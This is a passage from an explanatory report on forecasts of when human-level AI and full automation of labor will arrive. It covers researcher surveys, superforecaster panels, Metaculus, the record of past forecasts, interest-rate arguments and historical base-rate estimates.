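Since 2022, researchers' expected waits for HLMI and FAOL have both shortened, and so has the gap between them in years. But the wait for FAOL has grown relative to the wait for HLMI, from 3.8 times as long in 2022 to 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

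### Why every occupation takes longer than every task

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey*, Grace and colleagues reason that an occupation is either a complex task or made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task (HLMI), full automation of labor (FAOL) should already have happened or be close. Mowshowitz asks whether researchers really expect AI to do everything better than people while the world "effectively sit[s] on that for several generations". AI would also be doing the AI research during that time.

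The economist Jakub Growiec also thinks FAOL should come only slightly after HLMI. He imagines a firm that automates every job except the chief executive's. The human chief executive slows the whole firm down, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and a competitor that has automated that job too drives the firm out of business. This is a good reason to expect firms to use the machines once they have them. But the FAOL question is about whether machines "could be built", so slow adoption shouldn't affect the answer, which makes the gap even harder to justify.

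The fitted curves did not create the gap. It is already there in the answers people typed in, as the median responses from 2023 in Adamczewski's analysis show:

| What respondents had to supply | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
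| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Forecasts for tasks (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and occupations (full automation of labor, or FAOL) differ widely in both versions of the question. Respondents who gave a number of years put the 50% point 50 years later for FAOL than for HLMI. Those who gave a probability rated HLMI within 20 years fifteen times as likely as FAOL.

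The table also shows that the form of the question affects the answer, even when the milestone and its definition stay the same. The typical respondent asked for a number of years thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, or by 2043. The typical respondent asked for a probability gave only 30% for the same period and didn't reach 50% until 40 years, or 2063. One possible reason is that asking how many years something will take suggests that it will happen, while asking for a probability makes it easy to answer zero. Adamczewski finds that asking for a probability produces later dates for other milestones as well.

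Inattention probably doesn't explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Ordinary carelessness would scatter the answers in both directions, but the FAOL date has been much later than the HLMI date in all four surveys. A researcher rushing through a fifteen-minute survey might read "every task" as "most tasks I can think of", but to produce the gap, many people would have to make that mistake about "every task" and avoid it for "any occupation". AI Impacts also tested its questions by having people think aloud while answering them, as Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

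The word "occupation" does not seem to cause the late dates either. AI Impacts also asks about individual occupations, including retail salesperson. In 2023, about 85% of respondents who gave a number of years thought machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do that job by 2043. Researchers readily give early dates for a particular occupation but late ones when the question covers all occupations.

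This makes the questions leading up to FAOL a likely cause of its later forecasts. People who get the HLMI question read a definition and then give their forecast. People who get the FAOL question are first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked to name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. They have probably just given that occupation a late date when they reach FAOL, so they can hardly give an earlier date for full automation.

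If this is right, the later date reflects more careful thought in one respect. Both dates depend on the last task or occupation to become automatable, so a respondent who hasn't thought about the hardest case hasn't really answered the question. The 2042 estimate for HLMI would then be earlier than the one researchers would give after some reflection. The evidence is not conclusive, because the lead-in and the FAOL wording always appear together. Asking about FAOL without the lead-in, or about HLMI after naming the hardest task, would separate their effects. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large, and that differences in the definitions and the way it asks the questions may contribute.

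Beliefs about physical work could also explain the gap, but only if AI researchers forget about physical work when they read the word "task". Someone who thinks robots will take decades longer than software would give a late date for full automation, since occupations include plumbing and surgery. That person should give an equally late date for HLMI, because those occupations are made up of tasks. Researchers may overlook this because a task in their own work is usually a well-defined, scored problem on a computer.

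Respondents were also more sharply divided over FAOL than over HLMI. When Adamczewski plotted how likely each person thought FAOL was by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. Many of the people near zero may be thinking of an occupation that they believe machines will never be able to do. Their answers pull the average date far into the future, so the 2098 date is partly a compromise between people who expect full automation this century and people who hardly expect it at all.

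Adamczewski proposes combining the two questions and using the median instead of the mean. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. A combined date prevents people from choosing between 2047 and 2116 to suit an argument, which matters because he also found that the HLMI date gets far more publicity. But 2073 is not a more accurate measurement of what researchers believe. If one of the questions misled people, combining its answers with those to a better question carries the error into the result. When a report gives a single year for what AI researchers expect, readers need to know which question it came from to interpret it.

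### From human-level AI to superintelligence

HLMI is a demanding milestone, but machines could reach it by doing every task better than human workers without being far better, as superintelligence would require. Only a few surveys have asked how long it would take to get from HLMI to superintelligence.

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Their 170 respondents came from two conferences on the theory of AI and AGI, a Greek AI association and a list of the most cited AI authors. Müller and Bostrom defined human-level AI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is easier to achieve than HLMI as AI Impacts defines it. Assuming such a machine existed, respondents estimated the chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within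 two years and within thirty. The median estimates were 10% and 75% overall, and 5% and 50% among the most cited authors. The most cited authors are probably a better guide to the wider field, because people who attend AGI conferences have usually decided that the subject is worth their time.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used a different definition and got a result between those two. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of HLMI. Adding 30 years to that survey's HLMI date of 2059 gives 2089, and adding them to the date from the fourth survey gives 2072. Neither sum is an actual forecast, but both show how much later a superintelligence date can be than the HLMI date in the headlines.

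The same respondents gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten, within 30 years of HLMI. They thought this more likely than vastly superior machines, but the two views are compatible. If a machine were slightly better than a good engineer and much cheaper, a company could run a million copies of it, and technology might advance very quickly even if no single copy were vastly better than the engineer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents to the first survey gave a median 20% chance of a dramatic acceleration within two years of HLMI.

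AI Impacts has also asked directly about an intelligence explosion. It presents an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and asks how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. In 2016 the answers were:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
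|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

AI Impacts reports that 51% of respondents in 2016 and 54% in 2022 gave the argument a chance above 40%. These figures include everyone who answered "about even", so they don't show that a majority accepts the argument. In 2016, only 29% chose "likely" or "quite likely", while 50% chose one of the two unlikely categories. The rise from 51% to 54% is small for six years in which AI improved so much.

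Interviews can clarify what researchers mean by their survey answers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes conversations with researchers about AI that automates AI research. They broadly agreed that AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research projects while people set the direction, and finally run complete research cycles itself. One participant expected tools that would add "5x" to coding speed. All but two participants were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it were a natural result of this process, though they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast it would be. Their willingness to discuss an explosion doesn't mean they expect one, so the interviews don't contradict the survey.

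The most recent survey to ask when superintelligence will arrive was small. The news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, in the first nine days of October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The survey defined superintelligence as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of fields. On that question, 5.9% thought it already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years.

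With 103 respondents, chance alone could shift a result such as 22.3% by about eight percentage points in either direction. The poll still indicates how much easier it is to satisfy "a wide range" of tasks than "every task". It also shows that people can expect superintelligence without expecting today's methods to produce it. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough, compared with just over half for AGI. Researchers who expect a breakthrough have to guess when it will come, and steady progress with existing methods gives them little help in guessing.

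### Can researchers forecast their own field?

Researchers can know how to train a neural network without knowing when machines will be able to do surgery. Grace largely accepts this. In the FAQ she writes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and that people should treat them as rough estimates. She also points out that the answers vary so much that most individuals must be far off, although the group's average could still be good.

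She defends the surveys by arguing that everyone who makes policy already relies on some guess about the future. Where nobody has a trustworthy model, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She also values the surveys because they disproved a common claim that nobody working in AI was worried about it. Both points are reasonable, but neither gives much support to a particular year. The surveys can establish only what researchers believe, so anyone arguing that HLMI will arrive around 2042 needs a further reason to trust researchers' judgement on this subject.

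The 2023 respondents also made some shorter-term forecasts that can soon be tested. They gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website and to fine-tune a language model. But accurate forecasts of such tasks would be only weak evidence that their HLMI forecasts are accurate, because researchers build websites and fine-tune models themselves and have no comparable experience of automating all human work.

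Question wording can affect probability estimates even more than dates. Grace cites a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues on the risk of human extinction. People who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave probabilities nearly a million times lower than people who saw the ordinary question. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, only one study has found this, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily better. Her general response to framing effects is to ask several versions of each question and publish all of them. This is good practice, and it revealed the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but it doesn't settle which answer to use.

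### Who answers

One in ten people invited to the fourth survey completed it, compared with 15% in 2023 and a somewhat higher share in 2016. Grace argues that these rates are normal for a survey of this kind, citing a 2003 analysis by Hamilton that found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A large 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%.

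A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Critics have worried mainly that people who fear AI are more likely to take part. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by describing the subject vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", paying respondents about $50 and sending several reminders. In 2023, about 95% of the people who answered any questions finished the survey, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very capable AI gave a median 5% risk of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

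A commenter in an online discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, considered how strong the response bias would have to be. If 20% of all researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more but the survey found about 40%, the worried researchers must have been roughly three times as likely to answer as the rest. The commenter thought even a twofold difference would be surprising for a survey presented as being about progress in AI.

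These arguments are fairly convincing about risk, which is usually the critics' concern, but they are less helpful for timelines, because someone can expect HLMI soon without fearing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a different concern, that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential and therefore expect faster progress. AI Impacts found that people who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and that they expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for that would make the forecast date earlier.

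The invitation list is also biased, and a higher response rate would not fix that. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its invitees. Staff at these companies see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also have more reason than academics to believe in their employers' plans. Including more of them would probably make the forecast dates earlier, but nobody can say whether it would make them more accurate.

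The age of the answers is a more serious problem for anyone using the fourth survey now. Researchers completed it in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results 21 months later, compared with about three months for the 2023 survey. Grace writes in the FAQ that AI survey results are "much more interesting sooner than later". The HLMI date moved by twelve years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so opinion could easily have changed again in 21 months.

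Between the last two surveys, which were fourteen months apart, the forecast date moved five years earlier, to 2042. At that rate, it would have reached about 2035 by the time the results came out. This extrapolation is only a guess, and an odd one, because researchers who could foresee moving their forecast to 2035 should already have said 2035. Respondents to the fourth survey also did not know about the advances of 2025 and 2026 or METR's November report. The 2042 date is best understood as what researchers who publish at these venues thought about one of the two questions at the end of 2024.

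## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and their record

AI Impacts surveys researchers because they have published papers on AI, regardless of their forecasting record. Forecasting panels and prediction platforms put more weight on forecasting skill. They ask precise questions, let people discuss and revise their answers, and score the answers once the outcome is known.

A common scoring rule counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the gap between that number and the forecast. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get their best average score by giving the probability they believe.

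*Superforecasters* earned the title through unusual accuracy, most of them in geopolitical forecasting tournaments and others on an open forecasting website, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Their advantage is real, but researchers have measured it over much shorter periods than the decades that AGI forecasts usually cover. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

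### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for four months, ending on 31 October 2022. They worked in teams, wrote explanations of their forecasts and competed for prizes for the most useful ones. For questions that nobody could settle for decades, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to take a distant question seriously, but it can't penalise a mistake that everyone shares.

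Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median forecasts on two questions. The first was when a single "advanced AI" system would be able to pass a two-hour conversation test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The second was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

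| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median date | 2060 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% interval | 2035–2120 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, so the right-hand column reflects the opinions of a handful of people.

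A follow-up survey without prizes produced much later dates. Superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a single year, but only a 3% chance of growth that fast by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so some of them must have contradicted themselves. The AI experts' answers were further apart, at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

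The tournament's participants still disagreed after four months of argument. The spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI narrowed by 38%, while the spread of AI experts' dates widened by 35%. Karger and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting existential risks* that there was "minimal convergence of beliefs" across the tournament as a whole. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament closed, so these dates are best read as what careful people thought just before the AI boom.

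### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Asking the same people again shows whether they have changed their minds, which a survey of new respondents can't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

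The AGI forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labor. A system that matched the best lawyers and programmers but only average architects would not qualify, nor would one that a company kept for internal use.

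The experts' median of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047. On the same assumption, the experts gave the years by which they saw a 25% and a 75% chance. Multiplying each of these chances by 80% removes the assumption:

| By the end of | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
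|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises steadily.

The panelist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other, which is why medians don't multiply exactly. Three imaginary panelists show how large the error can be:

| Panelist | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens | Overall, by 2050 |
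|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Third | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' overall chances is 25%. Pairing the same answers differently could raise that median above 40%. Readers would need the individual responses to tell whether the real panel's figure is too high or too low.

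Panelists are also predicting a vote, so their answers depend on how quickly they expect future colleagues to accept that AGI has arrived. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question that asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would describe progress as "rapid", because readers could mistake the answers for the probability of rapid progress. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and that everyone will recognise it if it comes, should expect nearly all panelists or almost none to choose "rapid". The panel's organisers corrected their description of the question but said the problem didn't affect their main findings. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking directly for the probability of a majority.

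Most panelists changed their views only slightly over nine months. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and revise them whenever they like. It has two long-running questions about AGI, and both require a single system to pass a set of tests.

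Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a system to pass a fairly easy conversation test, work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is harder, with a two-hour conversation test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which repeats the criteria. The system must also answer difficult questions across many subjects, solve programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a model car.

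The medians moved as follows:

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Winter 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| Summer 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | No reading | June 2033 |
| Spring 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in two years. Nineteen months later they still expected it in about two years, and the median date was back where it had been in 2022. AI improved greatly in the meantime, so the question's criteria may partly explain why the expected date moved later. The question stays open until some system meets every test, and one test involves a video game from 1984, which AI companies have little commercial reason to train their best models on.

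The expected wait for general AI changed more. On Metaculus, it grew from about five years in early 2025 to almost eight by October, when the median date was June 2033, then fell to a little over six by July 2026. Well-known individual forecasters followed a similar pattern. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone in the comparison who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Over roughly the same months, the Metaculus median for general AI moved only nine months earlier, to September 2032 as of March. All these readings came before METR's November report on Anthropic.

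The Metaculus date of 2032 and the panel's date of 2050 differ partly because they refer to different events. A system could pass every Metaculus test without outperforming the top tenth of professionals in every office job. The panel's definition, unlike Metaculus's, doesn't require the system to build a model car. Neither milestone is superintelligence, so using these dates to forecast it also requires an estimate of how long takeoff will last.

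### How the forecasts turned out

By the time Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* appeared, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these concerned AI's performance on specific tests. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and they did better than most participants expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The forecasters had given these outcomes the following probabilities:

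| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95 under the squared-error rule, where 1 is the worst possible score. The experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, which is better but still very poor.

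If the four outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' a chance of about 1 in 500. But all four resulted from the rapid improvement of large language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The record is still good evidence that superforecasters understood AI progress less well than the experts did in 2022.

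The same forecasters were too optimistic about other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured far less than either group predicted. A general habit of underestimating technology therefore doesn't explain their errors about AI.

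Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that assumed no change or one that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't beat the trend formula. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such formulas.

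The newer panel has also underestimated the pace of progress, even months ahead. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. According to a note below the article, the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump in ability was smaller than it appears from the percentages.

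The spring 2026 survey asked about METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the best AI had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Experts didn't expect the figure to reach 8 hours until 2030, although that is less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result. Superforecasters expected it sooner, in 2028.

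Todd's October 2026 comparison, which judged company leaders only slightly too optimistic, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, although mathematicians have yet to formally validate the proof.

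Todd also checked his own forecasts as a member of the panel. He had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says he had often forecast a rate of progress between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, but the faster one continued. His comparison covers a period of fast progress, which favors people who always expect fast progress, so company leaders might do much worse in a slowdown.

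Other forecasters did well at predicting AI benchmark results over one year. Epoch AI examined predictions that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most had heard about the exercise through a newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
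| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were close on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on the other two. They missed by more on revenue, which came to nearly twice their forecast. Forecasters can therefore predict a year of benchmark progress reasonably well, but even those who expected AI to transform the world soon didn't foresee how quickly it would make money.

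Software can now make such forecasts too. Hindustan Times reported that an AI won Metaculus's seasonal forecasting contest for the first time in September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. The contest covered questions that would be resolved by September, so the winner has no more of a track record on distant dates than human superforecasters have.

### From near-term misses to distant dates

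If experts who forecast AGI in 2050 underestimate AI progress over the next year, it seems natural to move that date earlier. How far depends on what they expect in the 24 years between 2026 and 2050. If they expected steady improvement in the skills that benchmarks measure, and the real pace is twice as fast, the 24 years become 12 and AGI arrives in 2038. They may instead have expected only 6 years of that kind of progress, followed by 18 years of making AI reliable, affordable and good at jobs that no benchmark captures. Doubling the speed of the first part then moves the date only three years earlier, to 2047.

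Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This matters most for forecasts of transformative AI, whose definition usually requires such effects, and less for forecasts of when AI could take over AI research inside a company.

Past accuracy also gives little help in choosing between early and late forecasts of AGI. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected such machines later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The tournament's organisers found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on questions with known answers and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. This is only indirect evidence about timelines, because it concerns views about risk rather than AGI dates.

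Still, forecasters who have repeatedly been surprised in the same direction should expect AGI sooner than they did before, and superforecasters as a group seem to. In 2022 their median for advanced AI was 2060. In 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave 2047 for a definition that is harder to meet in most respects, though only on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. If Bostrom affirms AGI by then, the superforecasters, who gave that a 1% chance, will have been much less accurate than the AI experts, who gave it 9%. The result will barely distinguish the two groups if he doesn't.

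### What bond prices might reveal

Investors also forecast, and they lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that their beliefs about AI should affect *real interest rates*, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. Lenders would therefore demand higher rates in both cases. In a simple textbook version of the theory,

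r = ρ + γg + p

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience of 1%, γ equal to 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If growth rises to 20%, the rate is 21%. If growth stays at 2% but the yearly chance of extinction is 5%, the rate is 8%.

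Expectations of rapid growth from AI should raise long-term interest rates years in advance. An investor who was certain that growth would jump to 20% in twenty years would want about 9% a year on a thirty-year bond. Chow and colleagues observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that period or markets are badly underestimating it. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that the effect should appear even in US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. Bond prices may therefore be more informative about AI timelines than the share prices of AI companies, which also depend on which companies succeed.

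But the same theory implies that bond rates are an imprecise measure of probabilities. If the investor gave the jump in growth only a 10% chance, the required rate would be about 3.3%, barely above the usual 3%. Even at 50% it would be only about 4.8%, because an extra dollar is worth least in the futures where everyone is rich. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but they can't show whether investors give it no chance or a 10% chance.

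Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less valuable later, but new and better goods may make it more valuable. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2045 has a strong reason to save for it. If many people thought this way, rates might not rise even if investors expected transformative AI soon. Fear of extinction also has an uncertain effect, since people who might survive will still need their savings. Low rates are therefore weak evidence that transformative AI is far off. They also provide almost no evidence about the arrival of AI that outperforms every expert but takes decades to change the economy.

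## Estimates from the history of technology and of AI research

Surveys, panels and bond prices reflect people's opinions about AI. The *outside view* instead estimates when an event will happen from a class of similar cases, without studying how it would come about. A couple planning a new kitchen takes the outside view if they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took, rather than adding up the days for plumbing, wiring and tiling. For AI, this means asking how long people usually take to solve problems this hard, setting aside what today's systems can do. Most estimates of a century or more begin with this kind of argument.

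### Seventy years without success

The simplest version uses a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It assumes that every year of research has the same chance of producing AGI. Its *prior*, meaning what someone believes before looking at the evidence, is that every value of that chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After N years without success, the chance of failing again the next year is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

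AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 they had been trying for seventy years. Their chance of failing in the next year is 71/72, in the year after that 72/73, and so on. Multiply n of these fractions together and each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 71/(71 + n). The chance of success within n years is therefore

n/(71 + n)

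This gives 12% for the next ten years and 58% for the next hundred. It reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson explains why this answer is too optimistic. Applied in 1956, the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit, since counting in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%. Davidson compares the rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. We know that most buildings last longer, and a reasonable person in 1956 would have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

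### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50% chance of success in the first year with a chance of 1 in k. The chance of success within n years of 2026 is then n/(k + 69 + n), which is Laplace's formula when k is 2. He estimates k from four *reference classes*, or groups of similar cases. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for his values of k.

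| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Within 10 years of 2026 | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 2 | 12% | 58% |
| Ambitious goals of a serious research field, optimistic | 1 in 50 | 8% | 46% |
| The same, conservative | 1 in 300 | 3% | 21% |
| The same, lowest defensible | 1 in 3,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | At most 1 in 100 | At most 6% | At most 37% |
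| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1 in 130 | At most 5% | At most 33% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 | 4% | 29% |

Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak. The data on conjectures are the best, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He prefers a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess. At 1 in 300, the median wait from 2026 is 369 years.

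Under Davidson's formula, the long failure to build AGI is weak evidence that it is far away, though people often cite it as a reason to think so. If the yearly chance of success began at 1 in 300, seventy years of failure lower it only to 1 in 370. A very low probability for the next decade has to come mainly from believing, before research began, that AGI would take centuries.

An earlier starting year lowers the estimate only modestly if years of slow technological progress count for less. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since at least 5000 BC. Treating every year since then as a full attempt cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, but technology advanced slowly in most of those years. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, all the years before 1956 count as 139 modern years, and the chance falls from 4.2% to 3.1%.

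### Counting effort instead of years

A year of work by fifty thousand researchers should count for more than a year by fifty. In a second version of the model, Davidson therefore counts each 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even roughly how much work AGI will take, and because a thousand extra years would have increased the total by a far larger percentage in 1960 than they would now.

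The number of AI papers had been growing by 11.4% a year, while the research workforce in the United States had grown by an average of 4.3%. A year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half times as many attempts as a year in a typical field, which raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. A third version counts increases in the computing power that developers use for their largest system, which was growing even faster.

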